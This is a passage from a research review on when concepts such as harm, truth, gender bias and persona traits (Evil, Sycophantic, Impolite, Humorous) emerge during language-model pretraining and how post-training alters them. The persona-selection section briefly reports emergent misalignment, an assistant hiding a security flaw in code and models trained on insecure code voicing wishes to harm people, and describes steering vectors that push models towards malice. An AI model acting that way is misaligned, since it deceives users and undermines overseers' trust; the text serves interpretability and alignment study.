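To test whether the directions affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the activations of the finished assistant, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, and measured how often it refused. Without intervention, it refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent, and they remained unreliable even when scaled to a suitable size. Adding small amounts of the directions from about step 100,000 (420 billion tokens) onward changed the refusal rate predictably.

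Pushing the model towards harm sharply raised its refusal rate, in some cases to nearly 100%, but pushing it away from harm lowered the rate only a little. Harmfulness seems to be one of several reasons the assistant refuses.

Step 100,000 is a loose upper limit, because the researchers steered with directions from only six checkpoints across the run. The test is also demanding, because an early direction has to work in a model that has since gone through trillions of tokens and post-training. Ge and colleagues found that many features change direction during pretraining, so a direction could represent harm well in its own checkpoint but no longer represent it in the finished model. The Evil persona direction steered OLMo-3 7B after only about 13 billion tokens, which makes it doubtful that directions related to harm have no effect until 420 billion.

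A separate test suggests that something did change around this stage. It used the direction from each checkpoint to separate prompts at all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but poorly after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 (340 billion tokens) onward worked both during pretraining and after post-training. Because the test used the original, easy prompts, it shows that the direction had become stable but doesn't show that it had come to represent harm.

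### Why a model would represent truth

Truth is different because nothing in a sentence like "Sydney is the capital of Australia" marks it as false. A model can detect the error only by comparing the sentence with what it has learned. It will learn to make that comparison only if doing so helps it predict the next token, since training rewards prediction whether or not the text is true.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can use one false claim to predict others. Their evidence comes from news articles in which annotators marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. Both events were false in 0.09% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected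 by chance. This support is indirect, because a "false" event is one that the article presents as not having happened. If an article correctly reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation counts as a false event even though the statement is true.

To see whether this pattern is enough to produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy task. Each sequence has four tokens, x y x′ y′, made up of two subjects and their attributes, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. When the model predicts y′, it helps to know whether y was correct. With many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

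H₂(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

Tracking truth saves a full bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so the incentive to track it is weak in mostly accurate text.

### How true and false come apart

The simplest version of the model has one layer, which combines information from x and y. After training, the two tokens contribute roughly the following:

from x: β₁·(the attribute that belongs to x) − α₁·(x)

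from y: α₂·(the subject that y belongs to) − β₂·(y)

Each phrase in brackets stands for a vector, and the α and β values are positive. If x is France and y is Paris, the attribute that belongs to x is Paris and the subject that y belongs to is France. The two vectors for Paris cancel at least partly, and so do the two for France. If y is Rome, the four vectors (Paris, France, Italy and Rome) are all different and nothing cancels. Before any averaging, the squared length of the combined vector is larger for the false pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

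A linear probe can't read an activation's length directly, but the model's next operation, layer normalisation, makes it readable. It divides each activation by its length, so any component that is the same in every sequence ends up larger when the original activation is shorter. For example, suppose all four strengths are 1. After the layer averages the contributions and adds them to the token's own vectors, the activation at y has length √2 in a true sequence and √3 in a false one. Normalisation then changes a fixed component of size 1, such as the one that marks the token's position, to 0.71 in the true sequence and 0.58 in the false one. A probe can separate true from false by that number alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate them at this position in the toy model.

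The same step makes the model more confident after a true pair, because the vectors for its predictions also grow relative to the total. A false pair makes its predictions less certain, which the task rewards.

### Facts first, truth later

The mechanism can detect a mismatch only once the model has stored the fact that Paris belongs with France, so truth should become readable after memorisation. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this by training all the weights of a one-layer model on data with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true sequences. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. At that stage, it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. The truth of a sequence abruptly became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to use the distinction, making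 less confident predictions after false pairs.

A higher share of true sequences delayed this change. It still happened when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all of them were, because tracking truth could not then improve the model's predictions. The researchers found the same order in small transformers trained on simple English statements, such as where someone works, when neighbouring statements were either both true or both false.

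Large pretrained models behave at least partly as the idea predicts. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true statements as after two false ones. Probes on its middle and late layers separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. Adding the truth direction made the correct answer more likely, even after false statements.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from across pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a series of four statements and trained a probe to detect whether the earlier statements were true or false.

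| Step | Tokens | Facts completed correctly | Truth probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.1B | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 6.3B | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 10.5B | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 21B | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 42B | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 126B | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The abrupt second phase does not appear in the real model. Memorisation reached half its final level at about step 5,000, and the truth probe was halfway from chance to its final score by about step 10,000. The probe therefore took about twice as long as memorisation, compared with more than seven times as long in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the two models differ because a real model is exposed to new facts throughout training. False statements about Paris could become distinguishable from true ones long before false statements about a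 small town do.

The early scores are also noisy. The untrained network scored 0.38, which is 0.12 below chance, so the 0.59 at step 3,000, only 0.09 above chance, is weak evidence of anything. The researchers also did not find that layer normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia. The direction builds up gradually over many layers, so the toy model shows one way such a direction could arise, but not how it arises in Pythia.

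### Truth probes and their shortcuts

On untrained networks, truth probes perform much worse than harm probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using statements about which class an animal belongs to. It reports AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 for all four probes with the trained weights. In the OLMo-3 7B study, a truth direction for statements about cities also started well below the harm directions and rose during pretraining, but so quickly that the researchers suspected surface cues played some part.

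A truth probe's scores can also depend on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Suppose a direction gives a high score to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and a low one to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If it tracks truth, the scores should reverse when "is" becomes "is not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a general direction that handles both forms with one that works for affirmative sentences but gets negated ones backwards. At layer 7, the general direction accounted for about 10% of the variation related to truth, and the other for about 38%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. These are layers of a trained model, not stages of training, but a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could similarly show an onset before the model has a general truth direction.

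### Gender and stereotypes

Researchers have tracked gender bias through training for longer than they have tracked harm or truth. To develop this bias, a model first has to separate gendered words such as "she" and "he". It may then attach a gender to words that have none, such as "nurse".

*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) trained an LSTM on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia for 40 passes. A classifier on the model's word vectors could separate female from male words with 85% accuracy after one pass and 93% after three. The model went through several candidate units for gender in the first 30% of the first pass, then settled on one and gradually concentrated the gender information there. That unit mainly picked out female words, while information about male words stayed spread over the other units.

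Gender bias for 54 occupations grew fastest in the first half of the first pass through the training text, so it developed alongside the gender distinction. "Nurse" acquired a female bias before "receptionist" did. The researchers suggest that frequency explains this, since "nurse" appears 783 times in the text and "receptionist" 66. "Nurse" also has a stronger association with female words.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in larger models, using Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten training seeds for each size. The models began to match "herself" or "himself" to the right person between steps 100 and 1,000, or 0.2 to 2.1 billion tokens. At the same time, they suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. Their preference for stereotyped sentences, measured with the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, rose at around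 the same point but less sharply. The bias scores varied a great deal between seeds, which the researchers attribute to poor benchmarks rather than real differences. CrowS-Pairs scores from one training run are therefore not enough to show when a bias appears.

*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores in BERT and RoBERTa can also change later in pretraining. By contrast, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, found that bias in a small model trained on about 100 million words appeared early and then levelled off, while language ability continued to improve. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word to the training text clearly reduced the bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced it only slightly, so most of the reduction came from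 balancing the genders.

A classifier can read a distinction from a model's activations even when the model doesn't reliably apply it in a sentence. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model on Dutch books and tested whether a classifier could read gender from its activations for words the classifier hadn't seen. Accuracy passed 68% by the end of the second pass through the data and levelled off above 92% after the twentieth. They then gave the finished model sentences such as "She is a plumber" and checked whether the activation for "plumber" fell on the female side. It often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun. The model had learned which words are female and which jobs men usually do, but it did not reliably combine this knowledge with the rest of the sentence.

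### Vocabulary and meaning

The dates in this area range from before training to 420 billion tokens, largely because the tests measure different things.

| Result | Tokens | What the test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts separate (OLMo-3 7B) | 0 | Differences in words and format |
| Gendered pronouns match their subjects (small Pythia models) | 0.2B to 2.1B | Word gender and some grammar |
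| Relations between kinds of harm settle (OLMo-3 7B) | About 4B | Mostly similarities between prompts |
| Five trustworthiness datasets become readable (Amber) | Early, with no exact date | Uncertain, without a lexical floor |
| Truth probe is halfway to its final score (Pythia-6.9B) | About 21B | Knowledge of particular facts |
| Harm direction steers the finished assistant (OLMo-3 7B) | 420B or earlier | A direction that survives later training |

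The truth result is the most likely of these to concern meaning, because a probe needs more than the words of a statement to classify it as true or false. In the toy task, however, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject in the training data. A model trained on text that repeats a misconception could therefore represent the misconception as true and a correct denial of it as false.

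## When persona traits appear

Minimal pairs work poorly for character traits, because a trait usually shows in how someone behaves over several sentences. Researchers therefore look for traits in text the model writes. In OLMo-3 7B, this approach first produces working directions for malice, sycophancy and rudeness after about 13 billion tokens. The direction for humour appears later and stays weak.

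### How to make a persona vector

Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025, using two instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. As Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) explains, the method needs only the name of a trait and a description of it. An automated pipeline then works through these steps:

1. Write instructions that call for the trait and instructions that call for its opposite, and have the model answer the same questions under both.
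2. Have a second language model, the judge, score the answers, and discard any that don't show the intended behaviour.
3. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over all the answers of each kind.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

The result is

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average activation for answers with the trait and h̄⁻ is the average for answers without it. Chen and others then checked each vector by steering with it. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

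Base models need a different first step because they continue an instruction instead of following it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore described a character in the third person. One malicious description begins "Alex operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", while its counterpart presents Alex as a helpful man with strong ethics. After the description, the model completes an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", in up to 64 tokens.

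For each trait, they combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 situations. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. They then steered with

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation at one layer, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. If activations are typically 20 units long and c is 0.5, steering adds a vector of length 10.

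The test used 20 new situations that didn't describe Alex, with ten continuations of each. The steering effect is the average trait score with steering minus the average without it. This average can rise because a few continuations became much more malicious, rather than because all of them became slightly more so. In one test on the finished base model, the Evil vector raised the score by 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The result would be roughly the same if one continuation in seven scored 80 and the others stayed at zero.

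### Four traits in OLMo-3 7B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this procedure to 17 checkpoints, 11 of them from the first 210 billion tokens. They chose four traits, which they call Evil, Sycophantic, Impolite and Humorous. The table gives the steering effect at some of the checkpoints.

| Tokens | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2B | Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent | Incoherent |
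| 8.4B | No trait | Incoherent | Incoherent | No trait |
| 12.6B | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | No trait |
| 21B | (8.7) | (8.8) | 13.6 | (1.2) |
| 29B | 20.4 | 17.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| 42B | 11.5 | 20.9 | 22.5 | (−1.0) |
| 210B | 17.8 | 7.2 | 11.4 | (1.8) |
| 415B | 15.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
| 2.97T | 17.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
| 5.93T | 19.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| 6.08T | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

("Incoherent" and "No trait" give the reason why no vector could be built. Effects in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last row is the finished base model, after midtraining.)

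Vectors for Evil, Sycophantic and Impolite could first be extracted at the same checkpoint, 12.6 billion tokens or about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The previous checkpoint in the sample is 4.2 billion tokens earlier, so the three traits could have appeared in any order within that gap. Only Humorous was clearly later, at 21 billion tokens, and at 38 billion the method failed again because too little of the text was funny.

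The paper concludes that Evil saturates by about 12 billion tokens, while humour barely emerges by the end of pretraining. The estimate for Evil is too early, because in the paper's own figures the effect of the Evil vector doubled between 12.6 and 29 billion tokens. The effect then stayed between 10 and 20 points, so about 30 billion tokens would be closer. The Impolite vector's effect started higher and kept growing, from 17 points to around 40.

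Changes between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. The effect of the Sycophantic vector jumped from 7 points at 210 billion tokens to 42 at 415 billion, then fell to 14 by 3 trillion. There is no obvious reason for the model to become so much better at flattery and then lose most of the gain. With only 20 test situations, a few can change the average substantially.

The weak effect for humour also has a partly technical explanation. To keep the output coherent, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered Humorous at a later layer than the other three traits and at a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Weaker steering should have a smaller effect, but it can't explain the failures at 12.6 and 38 billion tokens, which came before any steering.

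The researchers suggest that traits appear earlier when they are more common and simpler in the training text. Malice is common online and easy to express, whereas a joke depends on what the reader expects. This explanation is plausible and fits both theories of why some distinctions come first, but the researchers didn't count how often each trait occurs. Ai2 publishes the OLMo training data, so someone could use a classifier to label a sample of it for all four traits and compare their frequencies with when they appear in training.

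### What an extraction date means

These dates are upper limits because extraction needs coherent text. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's text was incoherent for all four traits, so the method can't show whether the model represented malice at all by then.

A model can represent a trait even when researchers fail to extract a vector for it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, a fully trained open model from OpenAI. The model refused to write the malicious examples, so they had nothing to average. They then extracted a vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model, and this vector steered the original towards malice. With an early checkpoint, extraction fails because the checkpoint writes badly rather than because it refuses, but that failure also doesn't show that the representation is missing.

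The order of the traits may therefore reflect which ones a partly trained model can write. Malice takes only a few words. In one continuation from the 21-billion-token checkpoint, steered towards Evil, the only way for Alex to get rid of business rivals is to kill them. The judge gave this 89.5 out of 100 for malice. A continuation steered towards humour, in which Alex traces the internet back to a well-known troll named Squid, scored 38.5. A joke needs a set-up and a surprise that fits it, which is hard for a model that often becomes incoherent within a sentence or two, so the model might recognise jokes long before it can write them.

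Researchers could test whether a model recognizes a persona, separately from whether it can write as one, by giving every checkpoint the same finished text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this approach for another purpose, to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. They had instruction-tuned models play 275 roles, such as a jester or a consultant, and computed a vector for each role. For Gemma 2 27B, they also ran the tuned model's answers through the base model and computed role vectors from its activations. The main directions along which roles differed were nearly identical in the two models.

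The same procedure would work on early checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, including the untrained network, because the checkpoint only has to process the text. The resulting date would be more comparable to the probe dates for moral words. But word cues would again be a problem, since malicious stories contain words like "kill" and "suffer", so the researchers would need a lexical floor and a transfer test.

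### Changes in direction and content

The persona vectors changed considerably after they first appeared. A trait's earliest vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with its vector at the end of pretraining. Later vectors were steadily closer to the final one, with the largest changes early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret this as gradual refinement of a persistent direction, noting that early vectors can still affect the fully tuned assistant.

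Noise could account for part of the change. An early checkpoint produces fewer usable continuations, so its average is less exact, and errors in a vector pull its cosine with any other vector towards zero. If r₁ is the cosine one would get between two independent estimates of the early vector, and r₂ is the same for the final vector, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

If r₁ is 0.25 and r₂ is 0.9, an observed cosine of 0.3 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.63, or an angle of 51 degrees. Researchers could estimate r₁ by splitting the early continuations into two halves, extracting a vector from each, and comparing the two vectors. Some of the rotation may also be unrelated to personas, since Ge and colleagues found that most features in Pythia changed direction early in training.

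To see whether the content of the traits changed as well, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model sort the malicious continuations into four types from the work of the psychologist Roy Baumeister:

- instrumental evil, which uses harm as a means to an end;
- threatened egotism, which lashes out after a challenge to one's pride;
- idealism, which justifies harm by a moral cause;
- sadism, which harms for pleasure.

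Threatened egotism and idealism were rare at every checkpoint. Sadism became more common early in the development of the Evil persona. The researchers used three types of sycophancy from the ELEPHANT benchmark: validating someone's emotions, accepting a doubtful premise, and indirectness, which means avoiding a direct answer to a problematic view. Indirectness declined throughout pretraining.

These labels describe the text used to build the vectors, which the prompts influence. The malicious description quoted above also says that Alex finds satisfaction in other people's pain, which is close to a definition of sadism. A model that became better at following the description would therefore write more sadistic continuations, even if its general idea of evil stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts partly explain the overall profile. Descriptions that call Alex cruel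 without giving a motive would better test whether sadism grows.

### Descriptions, dialogue and stories

Malicious characters appear in many kinds of text, so the vector might depend on the kind of prompt used to extract it. For Evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors from dialogues in which Alex speaks next and from short stories. They tested each vector on all three kinds of prompt in the finished base model.

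| Vector extracted from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every combination except the dialogue vector on stories had a statistically significant effect, eight of the nine in total. The kind of test made more difference than the source of the vector. Dialogue was the easiest to steer and stories the hardest. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the dialogue vector had the highest average score instead of the lowest, so the differences between the vectors' scores aren't reliable. The choice of judge hardly affected the vectors themselves. For each of the four traits, the vectors built with the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93.

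The comparison of prompt styles used only the last checkpoint, so it is less clear whether style matters early in training. At that checkpoint, 72% of the continuations from descriptions passed the judge's filter, compared with 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues. At 12.6 billion tokens, stories and dialogues might produce too little usable text to compute a vector. If the researchers had relied on dialogues, they might have reported that persona traits appear later in the same model.

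The three vectors also point in different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5, and emphasise different kinds of malice. Steering with the description vector produced more threatened egotism, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. Several directions can evidently make a model write malicious text, and there is no obvious reason to call one of them the model's representation of evil.

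Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how this can happen. For a small change v to the activations, the change in the output is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that depends on the model and the prompt. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. A steering test alone can't tell them apart.

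In their experiments, vectors from two extraction methods had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but similar effects on five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. The two vectors at −0.54 point in partly opposite directions, so possibly neither had much effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) is stronger evidence that dissimilar vectors can have similar effects, because the effects there were substantial. Vectors for critical roles had 68% to 98% of the effect of a vector built to reduce sycophancy, although their absolute cosines with it were all below 0.17.

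Successful steering at 12.6 billion tokens therefore shows that the model had a direction that could be used to steer malice by then, but the model may not yet have been using that direction to predict how malicious characters behave.

### The replication on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B. The earliest, at 1.4% of pretraining, had been trained on about 17 times as many tokens as the first OLMo-3 7B checkpoint used for extraction, so the replication can't confirm that persona traits appear as early as they did in OLMo-3 7B.

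At the first checkpoint, the Evil and Impolite vectors already steered the model, with effects of 11 and 23 points. The researchers could extract a Sycophantic vector, but its effect wasn't clearly different from zero until 630 billion tokens. As in OLMo-3 7B, the directions changed gradually and sadism grew over training. Vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories again had cosines below 0.5 and could steer across formats.

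Two findings did not replicate:

- Indirect sycophancy didn't decline, so that trend may be specific to OLMo-3 7B or its training data.
- Humour was easier to steer than in OLMo-3 7B, even though Apertus rarely wrote funny continuations before its final checkpoints.

If humour came later than other traits because it is intrinsically hard, it should have been weak in both models, but it was weak in only one. The difference could come from the training data, the languages or the steering settings, and two models are too few to tell which. The result also shows that a model can have a useful humour direction while it is still bad at producing humour, which supports the view that traits appear earlier than their extraction dates.

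The curves for Apertus also contain an artificial step. Steering towards Evil at a strength of 0.5 made the early checkpoints incoherent, so the researchers used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 after that. The effect rose from 15 to 33 points between the checkpoints on either side of the switch, and most of that increase could be due to the stronger steering.

### What an evil vector captures

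A direction that makes a model write about killing rivals could represent a malicious character, or it could represent violence, hostility or unpleasantness in general. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two controls, at five checkpoints with three random seeds each. They steered with a random direction of the same length, and with a direction computed after shuffling the labels on the continuations, which keeps the text but removes the contrast. Both controls had effects near zero, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large.

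These controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the model would produce malicious text, but they can't show which difference between the two sets of continuations caused it. A cruel Alex and a kind Alex differ in their intentions, but also in their tone, the words around them and how pleasant the scene is, and the average includes all of these differences.

Several results suggest that trait vectors share a general component for good and bad:

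- In OLMo-3 7B, the Evil and Impolite vectors changed in parallel over pretraining, and the researchers suggest that the two may be intertwined.
- Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extracted directions for seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, from four tuned models. Desirable traits had positive cosines with one another, as did undesirable ones, while cosines between the two groups were between −0.20 and −0.45.
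- Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis of roles with 240 traits. The strongest direction ran from conscientious, methodical and calm at one end to flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.
- *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.75 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable", and 0.64 between those for "outgoing" and "careless". The paper attributes such overlaps to stereotypes in the training text.

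Apart from the first, these results come from tuned models. If early base models have a similar component, Evil, Sycophantic and Impolite may have become extractable together because their vectors share it. Humour is not clearly good or bad, so the component would contribute less to its vector. An easy first test would be to check the cosine similarities between the four trait vectors at 12.6 and 21 billion tokens.

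*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that steers the model towards harmful behaviour. The pretraining documents that activate it most strongly are quotations from morally questionable characters. This links a harmful persona in a finished model to characters in pretraining text, but it doesn't show when the feature formed.

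The controls used in *The Pain Axis* would also help in studies of persona traits. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction for pain in 25 models and compared painful situations with fear, anger and disgust, bad events, and bodily sensations that don't hurt. They also tried to reproduce the direction from static word vectors, which ignore context. Those vectors separated painful sentences from the controls fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, but didn't reproduce other properties of the direction, such as a stronger response to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering.

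In their results, the cosine between pain and negative emotion depended heavily on the comparison text. It was 0.21 when they contrasted pain with all the controls together, and 0.77 when they contrasted both concepts with neutral text. A vector for Evil comes from a contrast with kindness, so nothing prevents it from also capturing negative emotion.

The Evil test lacks comparisons with characters who share one of Evil's features but not its malice. Alex could be grieving, furious at an injustice, or a surgeon describing a bloody operation. Another version of Alex could be malicious without those features, planning a fraud in warm and courteous language. Researchers could extract a vector for each version at every checkpoint, steer with it, and have the judge rate the output separately for malice, rudeness, sadness and violence. They could then date the malicious persona to the first checkpoint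 where the Evil vector increased malice clearly more than the grief, anger and gore vectors did, which would be a much better estimate than 12.6 billion tokens.

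## What instruction tuning inherits and what it changes

Base models already contain directions that steer them towards malice, sycophancy and rudeness, so post-training doesn't have to create these traits. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue more broadly in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. There is good evidence that assistants inherit directions and concepts from pretraining, but post-training also seems to change how a model uses them, which the word "selects" doesn't capture.

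### Post-training as selection

To predict how a story, speech or forum thread continues, a model has to represent whoever is speaking. Marks and colleagues therefore describe pretraining as teaching the model a probability distribution over characters, or personas. Each post-training example, a prompt x with a response y, is then evidence about which character the Assistant is. They describe the update in words, but it has the form of Bayes' rule:

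P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) · P(persona)

For example, suppose the model starts with a probability of 90% that the Assistant is helpful, 8% that it is sarcastic and 2% that it is malicious. In a training example, the Assistant hides a security flaw in some code without being asked. If a helpful character would do this 0.1% of the time, a sarcastic one 2% and a malicious one 30%, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 2% to 71%. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters might have been equally likely to write it, and the probabilities would stay the same.

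This would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, and why they don't become broadly malicious if the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training prompts.

The persona selection model is hard to refute because it allows for many exceptions: post-training can also teach new skills, the Assistant can differ between contexts, and its character may not explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues also warn that the evidence may be biased. Representations that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, so researchers may mostly find the ones from pretraining.

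### Base-model directions in the finished assistant

The most direct test is to steer an assistant with a direction taken from its base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this with their persona vectors. Vectors from checkpoints trained on under 100 billion tokens still steered OLMo-3 7B Instruct, which had since been trained on trillions more tokens and gone through all three stages of post-training. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects.

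Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the model after each stage of post-training. SFT reduced the effect of the Impolite vector, probably because its example responses are polite, but increased the effects of the other three vectors. The next stage, DPO, which trains the model to prefer some responses over others, reduced the effects of Evil and Sycophantic. The final stage, RLVR, reduced them only slightly further. The researchers conclude that pretraining forms the persona and post-training changes how strongly the model expresses it.

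The drop at DPO may have occurred because DPO taught the model to resist malice, or because it moved the direction for malice so that the old vector no longer matches it. Researchers could test this by extracting a new vector from the DPO model. If the new vector steered strongly, that would mean the direction had moved.

The exploratory study of harm in the same model suggests that post-training changes the directions themselves. The largest change in the harm directions came between the base model and the SFT model, and it persisted through the later stages. Directions from after post-training also changed the assistant's refusal rate much more than directions from late pretraining. Harm is not the same as a malicious persona, but these results make it less likely that post-training changes only how strongly the model expresses existing directions.

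Apertus-8B is a clearer exception. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, about 87% of the way through pretraining, barely steered its instruction-tuned version, although they had steered the checkpoints they came from. Impolite and Sycophantic vectors from the same period mostly worked on the instruction-tuned model, and it was easier to steer overall than the instruction-tuned OLMo-3, so general resistance to steering can't explain the failure. Whether a direction that works during pretraining still works after instruction tuning may therefore depend on the trait and the model.

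### Moral concepts before and after tuning

The moral foundations also appear in base models. Yu and colleagues tested their directions for the five foundations on ordinary text, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They scored each post along a direction and measured how far the scores of posts about one foundation, such as loyalty, were from those of other posts. The foundations were separable in the base models on these posts too, but Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively changes this structure.

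The attention heads that produce moral answers change less. Liga and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions and found that each head's share of the total effect stayed much the same. The size of the effect changed more:

| Model | Change in total moral effect after tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −48% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −33% |
| Gemma-2B | −13% |
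| Llama-3.1-8B | −14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +20% |

In these models, tuning changed how strongly moral content affected the answer but not which attention heads carried the effect. Moral content already affected the base models' answers, and in some small models the effect was stronger before tuning than after.

### Moral framing that the base model doesn't use

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 moral dilemmas, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. For each event, they used one version that was sympathetic to the person acting, one that condemned them and one that was abstract. They then measured the model's verdict on whether the actions were justified:

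score = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

A logit is the raw number a model gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. Each extra point in the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by about 2.7.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Average rise in score from condemning to sympathetic | 0.04 | 12.18 |
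| Dilemmas where the score rose | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment of framing with judgment, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could distinguish the sympathetic and condemning versions in both models, but only the tuned model's verdict depended on the framing. Its average score was about −12 for condemning versions, an almost certain "No", and 0.1 for sympathetic ones, close to an even split.

The last row of the table is the cosine between two directions. The framing direction is the average last-token activation for sympathetic versions minus the average for condemning ones. The judgment direction is the output matrix's row for "Yes" minus its row for "No". If the two directions are aligned, a sympathetic framing pushes the model towards "Yes".

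The cosine was 8.4 times as large in the tuned model, but this ratio is less informative than it sounds because the base model's cosine was only 0.04. Konrad and colleagues found about the same value in the tuned model for irrelevant word pairs such as "cat" and "dog". Tuning therefore created a moderate alignment where there had been almost none.

### How the study tested for a causal effect

A cosine can't show that the framing direction causes the verdict. Konrad and colleagues therefore intervened on the tuned model's activations in three ways.

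The first was activation patching. They ran the model on one version of a dilemma, replaced the activation at the last token of layer 20 with the one from another version, and let the model finish. They then calculated

R = (patched score − original score) / (donor score − original score)

where the donor is the version that supplied the activation. R is 0 if the replacement has no effect and 1 if it changes the verdict completely. Inserting a condemning activation into a sympathetic run gave an R of 0.89, and the reverse gave 0.52. The difference may arise because the model leans towards condemning these acts anyway.

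Next, they replaced the output of ten attention heads with its average over all the dilemmas, which removed what the heads contributed about a particular framing. This reduced the effect of framing on the score by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads hardly changed the effect.

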